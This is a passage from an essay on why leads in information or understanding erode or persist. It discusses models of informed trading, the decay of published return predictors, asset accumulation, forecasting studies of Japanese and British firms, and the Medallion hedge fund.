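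Kyle also let the insider trade many times in a day. She then spreads out her orders, and as the gaps between trades shrink to nothing, all of her information reaches the price by the end of the day. Her lead in understanding is then gone, but she keeps her profit, which is her position. With the same amount of noise trading, her expected profit is $10,000, twice the $5,000 she would make in a single round.

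### Rivals copy it

Kyle's insider is the only trader with the information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), any trader can buy it at a fixed cost. As more traders buy it, each gains less, partly because the price reflects more of the information, so traders who paid nothing can learn from the price. More informed traders also share the gains from trading with fewer uninformed ones. Traders stop buying the information when the gain only just covers its cost.

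Suppose the mispricing in a market is worth $1 million a year in total to the firms that can spot it, and the research costs each firm $50,000 a year. If that total stayed the same as more firms did the research, 20 firms would do it and each would break even. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the total shrinks as prices become more accurate, so fewer than 20 firms would do it.

However, the reward for research cannot fall to zero. If prices reflected everything research could reveal, nobody would pay for research. Prices would then reflect none of its findings, and research would be worth paying for again. When information is costly, a market therefore settles at what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what research could reveal.

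When research is cheaper, the price reveals more of what the research would show, so those who do it have less of an advantage. In one case of their model, research can explain half of the variation in a share's return, and its cost multiplied by the traders' risk aversion is 0.1. The price then accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in what the research would reveal. If the cost halves, the figure rises to 89 per cent.

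In this model, no trader ends up better off than the others because they all pay the same cost for research. A firm that could do the $50,000 research for $20,000 would keep the other $30,000 a year as long as its rivals' costs stayed higher.

Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, found another exception. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, a share is worth the same to everyone. But banks bidding for cash from a central bank, for example, have their own needs as well as views of the market. Vives showed that such traders may still find information worth paying for even when prices combine everyone's information efficiently, as long as their valuations are not too closely correlated. Rivals should therefore find it harder to benefit from copying a firm's research into its own situation. This fits Barney's argument that firms gain an edge by studying their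 own capabilities.

### What happens after publication?

Copying is hard to observe, because firms rarely announce that they have done it. Academic finance provides an unusual test, since researchers look for characteristics that predict which shares will do well and then publish the recipe. The best-known study of what happens next is by McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*

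McLean and Pontiff collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. Over the years the original studies covered, the average portfolio earned 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month. Between the end of that period and publication, a gap averaging nearly five years, it earned 26 per cent less. After publication it earned 58 per cent less than in the original period.

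The 26 per cent fall mainly measures luck and selective reporting. If researchers test enough characteristics, some will predict returns by chance, and those will fail on new data whether or not anyone trades on them. The 26 per cent is an upper limit on this effect, because some traders may have read a draft and acted on it before publication. The fall after publication includes both this effect and trading on the research, so the difference between the two figures, 32 percentage points, is a lower limit on the effect of that trading.

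Share markets also became more efficient over these decades, which could have caused a similar decline. But when McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the average of all the others in the same month, the fall after publication was still 53 per cent. They also found signs of copying. After publication, trading in the shares concerned increased, and investors bet more heavily against those identified in the research as overpriced. Returns fell less for shares that were expensive or risky to trade.

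Later researchers mostly agree that the patterns were real. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) attributes only 10 to 15 per cent of the original returns to publication bias. It notes that the 26 per cent figure is imprecise because the periods before publication were short, and is loosely consistent with anything from 0 to 46 per cent. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) finds that most such predictors can be replicated and also work in new data from 93 countries.

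There is less agreement that copying caused the decline. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, studied 72 strategies whose risk-adjusted returns fell by 43 per cent after publication. Measures of how easy a strategy was to trade added almost nothing to predictions of which strategies would fade, although the easiest to trade should have faded most if copying were the main cause. Signs that the original researchers had fitted their strategies too closely to past data added a good deal. The best predictor was the year of publication, with newer strategies fading more. Falck and colleagues say this fits both explanations, since recent researchers may have searched harder for flukes and recent traders may copy faster.

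*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) may contain the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that predictors of stock returns fade because they are published. A computer searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, with no theory behind them. After the original sample periods, these predictors kept 51 per cent of their returns and the published ones kept 53 per cent. Since both groups faded about equally, publication may not have been what mattered. The timing of the decline also casts doubt on publication as the cause. The kinds of ratio that worked best from 1963 to 1980 did just as well, on average, until 2004, and then their returns fell to about 40 per cent of the original level. A general change, such as the spread of the internet, could explain this.

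Evidence from abroad supports McLean and Pontiff. In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) tracked 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. If the predictors had been flukes, their returns should have disappeared everywhere. Copying would be strongest where professional traders face the fewest obstacles, and the United States is a good candidate for such a market.

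Traders probably came to act on the same patterns, but it is unclear how many learned of them from journals and how many found them independently as computing and trading became cheaper. The answer affects how far secrecy can protect a lead, because a firm that keeps its method out of the journals still cannot stop a rival from searching the same accounts.

### Rivals change their behaviour

If a rival suspects that the other side knows something, it can destroy the advantage without finding out what that is. The farmer with the private flood forecast lost her advantage this way when her neighbour refused to sign. Governments that discover a leak change their ciphers even if they don't know which telegrams the other side has read.

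In Kyle's model, market makers can halve an insider's profit just by suspecting that she might be trading. If they had no idea, they would keep selling at $100, and she would make $10,000 by buying 1,000 shares worth $110 each. Once they allow for the possibility, they raise the price as orders come in, even without knowing what the shares are worth, and she makes $5,000.

The noise traders could react too. In the model they keep trading even though the insider profits at their expense, but real customers who keep losing may leave. If enough left to halve the variation in their orders, her expected profit would fall to $2,500. If all of them left, she could make no profit, even though she would still know exactly what the share was worth.

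Knowledge of rivals is especially likely to fade because rivals can change their behavior. A burglar who learns that the guard falls asleep at two o'clock has an advantage only until the guard changes his habits. A sandbank, by contrast, will not move because a competitor finds out that a ferry captain has charted it. A rival can also protect himself by becoming unpredictable. If the guard tosses a coin each night to decide where to stand, the burglar can understand his method perfectly and still not know where he will be.

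### The opportunity runs out

An opportunity can run out even if nobody copies or reacts to the actor who found it. A prospector who alone knows where the gold is will eventually dig it all up. Similarly, a trader who buys underpriced shares pushes up their price, so a strategy that earns a good return on $1 million may earn nothing on $10 billion. This is one reason the Medallion fund, a famously profitable hedge fund, limits its size.

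The most recent evidence on published predictors shows that little return is left for large investors. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 such predictors. The table gives their median return in basis points a month, before trading costs.

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 48 | 19 |
| Larger shares only | 26 | 7 |

A return of 7 basis points a month is less than 1 per cent a year, and Chen and Welch say that even small trading costs would eliminate it. Among larger companies' shares, the best predictor after 2005 earned 66 basis points a month, but only 6 after a correction for luck. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real and that investors have "traded away" most of the gains where large funds can operate. More of the gains remain in very small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Chen and Welch tested the methods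 as published, so a firm with its own data or a better way of combining predictors might still do well.

Some opportunities keep coming back. Algorithmic trading has eliminated short-lived mispricings in 42 share markets, according to research summarized in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), yet new ones appear whenever prices jump. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines a futures contract in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one jumps, the other takes a moment to follow, and a fast enough trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

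The median gap of this kind shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made traders faster, but the median profit from each gap hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Budish and colleagues estimated that exploiting the gaps in this one pair of securities was worth about $75 million a year. They attributed the persistent profit to exchanges handling orders one at a time, which lets whoever arrives first after a price jump trade at the old price, however small their lead. They proposed collecting the orders from each fraction of a second and settling them together in an auction, which would force traders to compete on price.

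Until exchanges do that, traders keep paying to be first. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links were soon faster still. In the economists' model, firms spend on speed until the spending equals the profit available, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders spend on research, and ordinary investors pay for it through worse prices. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react was fast enough for more than half of these gaps in 2005, but with the same equipment and understanding of the market would have been too slow for most of them six years later.

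## How can a temporary lead become a lasting one?

The ferry captain who foresaw the closing of the channel used her two-year lead to get a twenty-year lease on the deep-water berth. Whether the lease was profitable depends on the rent. If another firm had shared her forecast, the two would have bid against each other for the berth until the rent took most of the profit.

Barney applied this reasoning to every resource a firm needs for its strategy. If all buyers expect the same earnings from a resource, they bid its price up to roughly what it will earn. A firm that predicts those earnings no better than other buyers can then make above-normal returns only by luck.

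### Buying what others undervalue

Suppose a plot of land will be worth $10 million if the government builds a motorway past it and $2 million if it doesn't. Most developers put the chance of a motorway at 25 per cent, so the plot sells for 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = $4 million. One developer has good reason to put the chance at 75 per cent, which makes the plot worth $8 million to her on average. She buys it for $4 million and expects to gain $4 million.

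If a second developer had the same forecast, the two would bid the price up towards $8 million and the gain would go to the seller. A developer who shares the common view and pays $4 million will gain $6 million a quarter of the time and lose $2 million the rest of the time, for an average gain of zero. But if the motorway comes, he makes as much as the well-informed developer would, so an outsider who sees only the profit cannot tell whether he was lucky or had a better forecast.

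Walt Disney's company bought land in this way for its Florida resort. By its own account, it secretly acquired more than 27,440 acres over 18 months at an average of less than $200 an acre, or under $5.5 million in all. In May 1965 the Miami Herald reported that a law firm with $5 million in cash was behind a giant land deal near Orlando. Some people guessed that the buyer wanted an atomic energy laboratory, and one guessed "Disneyland East". Shortly after the company announced its plans later that year, a nearby acre sold for $131,000. The price of one acre is a poor guide to the value of the rest, but the company clearly paid far less than it would have paid under its own name. Its advantage over the sellers was that it knew its own intentions, the kind of self-knowledge that Barney stressed.

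Makadok and Barney (2001) later modelled firms deciding what information to acquire before they bid for a scarce resource that is worth different amounts to different firms. *Strategic factor markets: Bargaining, scarcity, and resource complementarity*, a later extension of the theory, argues that a firm can profit without better expectations if the resource complements what it already owns. For example, a berth might be worth $8 million to the company with the terminal next door and $5 million to anyone else. Even if everyone agrees on these figures, the company can buy the berth for less than $8 million, though the seller will bargain for part of the difference.

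### Assets that firms have to build

*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) argues that many of the most valuable assets are not for sale. A business school known for its teaching cannot buy a reputation for research, and a firm has to earn its customers' trust through years of honest dealing. The paper also argues that an asset anyone can buy gives no lasting advantage, because rivals can buy it too.

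"Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage" (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares an asset that a firm builds up over time, such as know-how, to the water in a bathtub. Research spending flows in through the tap, and some know-how leaks away as it goes out of date. A firm can change its research spending overnight, but its stock of know-how takes longer to change. How easily a rival can build up a similar stock depends on five things.

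One reason a lead can last is that catching up quickly is expensive. Crash research programmes typically achieve less than programmes that spend the same total over a longer time, so a latecomer has to pay more or wait. Dierickx and Cool illustrate the problem with a British lord's lawn, which took good soil, good seed and five centuries of daily watering.

It also helps to have a lot of the asset already. Laboratories with a large stock of know-how are often better placed to make the next breakthrough. A car maker with many dealers in a region can add another fairly easily, while a newcomer may struggle to sign up its first.

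Some assets depend on others. Where new products start from customers' requests, a firm without a large service network will hear fewer requests and may fall behind technically, even if it spends as much on its laboratories as its rivals do.

The effect of decay is less straightforward, because it does the most harm to whoever holds the most. The United States once made a secret warhead material called Fogbank, then closed the plant. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the responsible agency decided in 2000 to make it again, but most of the people who had worked on the original were no longer available. The agency had to reconstruct the process from historical records and eventually succeeded. Official answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describe the new material as at least as good as the old. A leader can still stay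 ahead in a fast-decaying asset if it can replenish its stock more cheaply than rivals can build theirs.

The last barrier to imitation is not knowing what causes success. Drug companies put money into many uncertain projects and a few earn very large returns, so a rival that copies everything the winner did may still find nothing. Even seeing a competitor's operations up close may not reveal why they work. In 1984 General Motors formed a joint venture with Toyota to learn its methods. Their California factory, staffed mostly by former General Motors employees, became about as productive as Toyota's Japanese plants, but General Motors still took many years to understand Toyota's methods and reproduce them elsewhere.

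#### How long does it take to catch up?

Suppose a leader has spent 10 units a year for so long that its stock has stopped growing, and a newcomer with no stock starts spending the same amount. If both lose a share δ of their stock each year, the newcomer has 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ of the leader's stock after t years.

| Yearly leak | Leader's stock | Newcomer after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
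|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 200 | 23% | 40% | 64% |

When the leak is fast, the leader's long history hardly matters. Knott, Bryce and Posen (2003), in *On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets*, found something like this in the pharmaceutical industry. Firms' stocks of intangible assets levelled off quickly, and an entrant only had to match an established firm's investment until that point to reach its level. They concluded that the need to accumulate an asset does not, by itself, keep rivals out. The study covers only one industry, though Dierickx and Cool had used that industry as an example. The table above also leaves out other barriers, such as the help a leader gets from the assets it already has.

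A rival may not need to build up the same asset. Xerox had an extensive service network for its photocopiers, but Canon designed small and medium-sized copiers that needed less servicing, so much of the network lost its value. Kodak's skill in coating film lost value in a similar way.

Barney replied that his theory also covers assets that firms build, because building them costs money too. If ten firms all foresee that customers' trust will be valuable, they may spend so much to win it that none of them profits. Dierickx and Cool had largely conceded this, since they set out to explain how an advantage lasts and thought it logically impossible to give rules for creating one. Peteraf (1993), in *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage*, combined the two arguments. She argued that a firm needs better resources than its rivals, little competition for them beforehand, and protection from imitation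 and substitutes afterwards, and that the resources must be hard to move. A brilliant scientist who could work equally well anywhere is an unlikely source of lasting advantage, because rivals can bid for him.

### Why knowledge makes learning easier

Understanding is an asset that firms have to build. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In an experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students with no programming experience.

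Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm with related knowledge can learn the next thing at lower cost. It can also judge better which new technologies will matter, so it is more likely to invest in the right ones. A firm that stops learning in a fast-moving field loses both benefits. It may not notice a new opportunity, and if it does, catching up will cost more than if it had kept learning. They call this "lockout" and point out that staying out can then be rational.

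Hiring experts solves only part of the problem, since new technical staff need time to learn how the firm works and what it needs. But rivals can have absorptive capacity too. A rival that does its own research in the same field is well equipped to understand and copy what the leader has found, so the lead over it should be shorter than over a rival that knows little about the field.

### What faster growth leaves behind

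A temporary lead can also become a lasting one through growth. Suppose two firms each start with $10 million of capital and reinvest all their profits. One understands its market better and grows by 6 per cent a year, while the other grows by 4 per cent. After t years, the ratio of their capital is (1.06/1.04)ᵗ. The better-informed firm is about 6 per cent larger after three years and 46 per cent larger after twenty, when it has $32.1 million and its rival has $21.9 million.

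If the rival then learns everything the leader knows and both grow at the same rate, the leader stays 46 per cent larger. To catch up, the rival would have to grow at 6 per cent a year for another twenty years while the leader grew at 4 per cent.

The larger firm may also find it easier to regain a lead. If a forecast costs $250,000 a year and raises the return on capital by one percentage point, it earns the larger firm about $320,000 and the smaller one about $220,000, so only the larger firm would profit from buying it.

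This calculation assumes the market has room to grow. If the better-informed firm has already used up its best opportunities, or its owners spend the profits, its temporary lead produces a much smaller lasting advantage. Keeping a growth advantage for twenty years is also difficult when rivals are trying to copy it.

### How fast does the lead itself fade?

Let L be the size of the lead. Each year, rivals erode a share e of it, and the leader adds a share r by learning from its use. After t years the lead is

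L(t) = L(0) × (1 − e + r)ᵗ.

With e = 0.30, the outcome depends heavily on r.

| Learning (r) | Lead left after 5 years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | Halves every 1.9 years |
| 0.10 | 33% | Halves every 3.1 years |
| 0.20 | 59% | Halves every 6.6 years |
| 0.30 | 100% | Stays the same |
| 0.35 | 128% | Doubles every 14 years |

The same rule applies to the growth example. If the leader's growth advantage starts at two percentage points and shrinks by 30 per cent a year, the leader ends up permanently about 7 per cent larger than its rival. If the advantage shrinks by only 10 per cent a year, because learning replaces most of what rivals erode, the leader ends up about 21 per cent larger.

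The erosion rate e depends on how much the leader reveals by acting, how easily rivals can hire its staff or collect the same data, and how much those rivals already know. Patents can lower e, though they work far better in some industries than in others. Complexity may lower it too. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China, when the paper was written, was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to American standards. Rapid technical progress usually raises e because it gives rivals more chances to overtake the leader.

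The learning rate r includes only what the leader learns beyond what its rivals learn, since a rival that learns just as much from its own customers keeps pace. It is high when the leader's actions produce information that rivals cannot get, and someone records and uses that information.

One reason to expect r to fall is that the easiest lessons tend to come first. In the photograph example, the second reading cut the variance from measurement error by half, while the hundredth cut it by only 1 per cent. Another reason is that experience can narrow what an organisation knows. Cohen and Levinthal note that people who practise one activity get better at it without gaining the varied knowledge that would help them understand something new. They also cite the "competency trap", in which a firm gets good results with an inferior method and so doesn't practise a better one long enough to benefit.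 If r starts at 0.35 and falls by 0.05 a year, the lead grows by 5 per cent in the first year, but only about a third of the original lead is left after eight years.

The formula also assumes that a bigger lead brings proportionately more learning. If the leader instead adds a fixed amount each year, say 3 points, while rivals erode 30 per cent of the lead, it settles at 10 points whatever its starting size. The lead then lasts as long as the leader keeps adding that amount, but it does not grow indefinitely.

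### When should an advantage last?

Secrecy can make an advantage last by keeping e low, as long as rivals cannot discover the same thing themselves and the leader can use what it knows without revealing it. Often the leader needs to keep the secret only until it has won a position. Disney needed about 18 months, and it owned the land by the time newspapers reported the story.

A position can last much longer if holding it doesn't require staying ahead, but such positions are rarer than the ferry example suggests. The management scholar Marvin Lieberman writes in an encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, that an early entrant's advantage lasts only with at least one of four things: technology it can keep to itself, resources it can seize first, customers who can't easily switch, or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. He adds that seizing resources first, as the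 ferry captain did, seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

The UCLA Anderson Review calls Lieberman "arguably the field's loudest skeptic" about moving first. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists what latecomers gain. They can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait until they know which technology and which customers matter, and enter when the technology changes. The pioneer may also be slow to adapt. A firm that understands a market early may therefore do best to let another firm enter first. For a firm that does go first, Peteraf suggests using the head start to build something harder to copy, such as a reputation for servicing the new technology.

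An advantage can also last because learning reinforces itself, which in the model means that r stays at or above e. Some writers expect this to happen with AI systems that speed up AI research. The model doesn't rule this out, but a single year of r above e is weak evidence that r will stay at or above e.

Finally, a leader can eliminate its rival before the lead runs out. Suppose two firms each have ten units of capital and bet one unit against each other every round until one is ruined. If one firm wins 55 per cent of the rounds because it understands the environment better, it has an 88 per cent chance of ruining the other. The contest takes about 76 rounds on average, so the lead has to last that long.

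A weak actor has a harder task. If the better-informed firm starts with only 3 units against 17, it wins 46 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent without the lead. It still loses more often than it wins because a short run of bad luck can ruin it before its understanding can help. Even a firm that wins may face new competition, since its bankrupt rival's engineers can find new backers and start again.

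## Do firms and investors that predict better stay ahead?

The Japanese government collects the kind of record needed to test the theory fairly. Every winter it asks all of the roughly 2,500 companies listed on the Tokyo and Nagoya stock exchanges how fast Japan's economy will grow in the fiscal year that starts in April. About 40 per cent reply, mostly from their planning, strategy or general management departments.

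### Forecasts and profits in Japan

Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy*, matched 25 years of these forecasts to the accounts of about 1,000 firms a year. They first checked that firms acted on their own forecasts. When a firm's forecast of growth was one percentage point higher, its investment grew about 2.5 percentage points faster the next year and its workforce about 0.2 points.

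A forecast error one percentage point larger went with profits about 8 per cent lower. This is less surprising than it sounds. If a firm earns 4 yen on every 100 yen of sales, 8 per cent of its profit is about a third of a yen, and a little overspending on staff and machines could cost that much. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials used, was 0.54 per cent lower by the paper's calculation. (The productivity measure is already a logarithm, so the estimate implies something closer to 0.7 per cent.)

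Forecast errors in both directions went with lower profits, by about 10 per cent for each point of optimism and 6 per cent for each point of pessimism, though the estimates are too rough to show that optimism costs more. Productivity clearly fell only after optimistic forecasts. A firm that wrongly expects a boom hires people and buys machines that it can't keep busy, while one that wrongly expects a slump has too few of both and loses sales, but keeps everything it has in use. The difference in productivity may not be robust, because the published version, *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2020), reports that errors in both directions predict lower productivity.

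The results also fit the idea that information is worth more when more depends on it. Tanaka and colleagues measured how strongly each firm's share price reacted to official announcements of economic growth. Among firms that did not export, the same forecast error was associated with about three times as much lost profit, in yen, in the half whose share prices reacted more strongly as in the other half.

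#### What the controls do

Tanaka and colleagues compared each firm with its own average, after subtracting what all firms had in common that year. A firm therefore counts as having forecast badly only if its error was unusually large for that firm and that year. A simpler comparison would confuse the effects of forecasting with the effects of the year and of how well the firm is run. Nearly everyone forecasts badly in the year of a crash, when profits fall too, and well-run firms may both forecast better and earn more for unrelated reasons.

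They also added each firm's average error over the previous five years to the analysis, but only the latest error predicted profits. If a bad forecast were only a symptom of bad management, which tends to persist, the average should have been the better predictor. They found no link between low profits and a worse forecast for the following year, which might have appeared if managers in trouble had no time to think about the economy.

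These checks cannot rule out the effects of other changes within a firm over time. For example, a capable finance director's departure in the autumn could worsen both the December forecast and the next year's profits, without the forecast itself affecting profits. A firm that misjudges the national economy may also misjudge something more important to it, such as demand in its own industry, and that second error may explain its lower profits.

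Comparing each firm with itself removes everything about the firm that never changes, including any permanent lead in forecasting, so the method can't show whether firms that forecast better than their rivals every year earn more as a result. The five-year average could have picked up slower changes in ability, but only 935 firms had long enough records. Their results are consistent with profits anywhere from about 30 per cent lower to 85 per cent higher when the average error is one point larger. The study is good evidence that firms do better in the years when they forecast well, but it provides almost none on whether good forecasters stay ahead.

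A lead in forecasting the national economy should be easy to match, because professional forecasters sell their predictions to anyone. Their typical error was about the same as the firms', but they made fewer extreme mistakes, so a firm could have avoided its worst errors by using their forecasts.

### Do better-managed firms forecast better?

*Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of firms than the Japanese study, which Nicholas Bloom also worked on. It uses a government survey of more than 20,000 British firms, carried out in July 2017, a year after the Brexit vote, and in November 2020, during the pandemic. Firms forecast GDP and their own turnover. Their answers to 12 questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1.

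Bloom and colleagues compared firms at the 10th and 90th percentiles of management scores. The better-managed firms' errors in forecasting their own turnover were 3.5 percentage points smaller, a fifth of the average error. Their errors in forecasting GDP were only 0.28 points smaller, or about 5 per cent. After adjusting for size, age, ownership, managers' education and other differences, the gap grew to about 4.3 points for turnover and shrank to about 0.14 for GDP. The advantage of well-managed firms was therefore mainly in predictions about themselves, where Barney thought a firm could gain an edge.

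Better-managed firms also seemed to know that their forecasts were better. The survey asked each firm for five possible outcomes and the likelihood of each, and better-managed firms gave narrower ranges for their own turnover. This matters because a firm that doesn't know its forecasts are good can't safely rely heavily on them. After the same adjustments, though, the ranges were only a few per cent narrower, while the errors were about a quarter smaller. For GDP, the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant.

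#### Which way does the causation run?

Firms that made larger errors in forecasting their own turnover later had slower employment and profit growth, and were less likely to survive until 2022. Bloom and colleagues say they cannot separate cause from effect, so these results don't establish that bad forecasts hurt the firms.

Bad luck can cause both forecast errors and poor performance. A firm whose largest customer goes bankrupt will miss its sales forecast and probably lay off staff, even if the forecast was sensible. Errors in GDP forecasts largely avoid this problem because every firm is predicting the same number, and one firm's misfortune barely changes it. Firms with larger GDP forecast errors had slower employment growth and were less likely to survive, but there was no clear link with profit growth.

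Another possibility is that successful firms forecast more accurately only because they were more optimistic. Better-managed firms expected faster growth, both for themselves and for the country, while the average firm in the sample was too pessimistic, so optimism made forecasts more accurate in those years. If most firms had been too optimistic instead, as many would have been just before the 2008 financial crisis, the same optimistic firms might have looked like the worst forecasters. Two survey rounds, both taken in unusually gloomy times, are not enough to tell whether these firms were better at forecasting or just more optimistic.

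Success may also lead to better forecasting. In Japan, larger, older and more productive firms made more accurate GDP forecasts, perhaps because they could afford planning staff or had more to lose from a mistake. An experiment that gave good forecasts to randomly chosen firms and followed them for a decade would test whether better forecasts make firms more successful.

Even if better forecasts caused the whole effect, it would be small. By the paper's calculation, a 3.5-point reduction in errors about turnover goes with about 0.34 percentage points more employment growth over the whole period from the survey to 2022. Bloom and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether good forecasters sustain higher productivity.

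### How long do high profits last?

Another line of research follows firms' profits for decades but does not measure what the firms understood. A standard reference, Wiggins and Ruefli's *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2002), found that only a very small minority of firms achieve superior performance and that it rarely lasts long. Their later comparison of two large samples, *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain over time.

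InformIT's *Persistent Winning and Losing*, an extract from a business book, reports that only about 30 of the 1,000 largest American corporations consistently and significantly outperformed their industry's average from 1992 to 2002.

Some of those 30 may have had no better understanding than anyone else. Suppose half of all firms beat their industry's average in the first year by luck, and a firm that beats it one year has a 75 per cent chance of beating it the next because customers, contracts and equipment carry over. Then 2.8 per cent of firms (0.5 × 0.75¹⁰) would beat the average in all eleven years. The comparison is rough, since the real winners also had to beat the average by a significant margin.

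A newer study is more favourable to the theory. *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources* (Wibbens, 2019) uses 30 years of data on more than 4,000 American firms to estimate that a competitive advantage lasts about 18 years on average, almost four times as long as the usual models imply. Those models consider only resources that affect profit directly, such as brands, patents and specialized plants. Wibbens added "higher-order" resources, which bring in no profit themselves but help a firm acquire others that do. Wibbens's later summary lists superior forecasts, strategic planning and skill at buying other companies as examples.

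This is close to the theory's account of how a lead in understanding lasts. A firm with better forecasts keeps buying the right plants and brands, so its profits can keep growing for years before they fade. But Wibbens did not measure anyone's forecasts. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Wibbens describes higher-order resources as intangible and hard to quantify. Wibbens uses a model to infer them from the pattern of profits, which would look the same if the firms were good at acquisitions and poor at forecasting.

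The 18-year estimate is compatible with the finding that only 3 per cent of large firms stay ahead. An advantage can fade slowly and still be too small, or too often outweighed by bad luck, to keep a firm significantly above its industry's average throughout a decade.

A firm's market position seems to slow the fading of high profits at least as much as its insight does. *Sustainable competitive advantage and profitability persistence* covers firms in 23 developed countries from 1985 to 2013 and finds that profits return to the average more slowly at firms with advantages such as size and market share. It finds no such effect for traditional measures of barriers to entry.

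The type of market matters too. Wibbens (2021), in *The role of competitive amplification in explaining sustained performance heterogeneity*, models markets where small differences between firms grow into large ones. The effect is strongest where firms compete for critical resources that can be used on a large scale, require large unrecoverable spending, and wear out quickly. Rapid decay widens the gap when a firm that has fallen behind decides that the spending is no longer worthwhile, because it soon has nothing left. If a newcomer keeps spending as much as the leader, rapid decay instead helps it catch up, since the leader's old stock of know-how shrinks faster.

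### The Medallion fund

The most famous case of lasting success through prediction is Medallion, a hedge fund run by Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies. Before fees, it returned an average of 66 per cent a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. Bradford Cornell, the professor in the title, calculated that $100 invested in the fund at the start would have grown to about $399 million before fees, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market.

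A fund with a 75 per cent chance of making money each year would do so 31 years in a row about once in 7,500 attempts. Among many thousands of funds, the unbroken record alone might therefore be luck, but an average return of 66 per cent a year is much harder to explain by luck.

Medallion's edge on any single trade is apparently tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. If each trade were an independent bet that won or lost the same amount, the average gain would be 0.5075 − 0.4925, or 1.5 per cent of the stake. The fund would have about a 40 per cent chance of being behind after 100 such bets, about 7 per cent after 10,000, and about one in a million after 100,000. Real trades are not independent, because many can go wrong together, so the true risk is higher. But a tiny edge can still produce a dependable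 profit over many trades.

A predictive edge also needs low trading costs and cheap borrowing. If trading costs took 1.5 per cent of each stake, the edge would be worth nothing, and Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, suspects that Renaissance is exceptionally good at keeping these costs low. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Simons, emphasizes the borrowing, which lenders offer cheaply because the returns are so steady. Borrowing helps to explain why, in Cornell's comparison, Medallion beat a hypothetical investor who knew in advance, every month, whether shares or Treasury bills would do better. That investor would have turned $100 into only $331,288, making one decision a month with no borrowed money, while Medallion borrows heavily to make vast numbers of bets with slightly better than even odds.

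#### Why the lead lasted

Trading strategies have typically lost about half their returns after publication, but Medallion has published nothing. Harvey points out that hedge funds usually leak ideas when employees leave, but Renaissance's staff tend to stay because the work is so profitable. The firm has also been willing to go to court to protect its methods. Other funds have tried and failed to match Medallion's returns, though in 2020 Harvey still expected rivals to work out the algorithms eventually.

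The fund also stays small on purpose. It has taken no outside money since 1993, and it appears to pay out most of its profits every year. Between 2010 and 2018 it earned more than 29 per cent a year after fees but stayed at about $10 billion. If it had kept all its profits, it would have reached at least $99 billion by the end of that period. Harvey counts this restraint among the reasons for the fund's long success, since its strategies work only with a limited amount of money.

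Renaissance's other funds, which accept outside investors and do not use Medallion's strategy, illustrate this limit. In 2018 Medallion gained 76 per cent, while the two other funds gained 8.5 and 3.2 per cent. The firm presumably had much the same talent and data available for all three, but its understanding produced much higher returns in short-term trades with a limited amount of money than elsewhere.

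Medallion is therefore strong evidence that a lead can last for three decades, even when rivals have every reason to copy it. It is also evidence that a lead need not keep growing. The fund earned its owners a huge income but could not reinvest it at the same rate. At 66 per cent a year, $10 billion would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years, and the fund would have run out of profitable trades long before then.

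It is harder to say how much of this came from understanding. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Medallion is a technology business that needs relatively little capital, so its percentage returns overstate its success. The consultant thought Hudson River Trading, a high-speed trading firm, would be a better comparison than an ordinary fund. Medallion is also famous because it succeeded, so we can't learn from its record how many funds with good models failed.

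### What did East Germany gain by spying?

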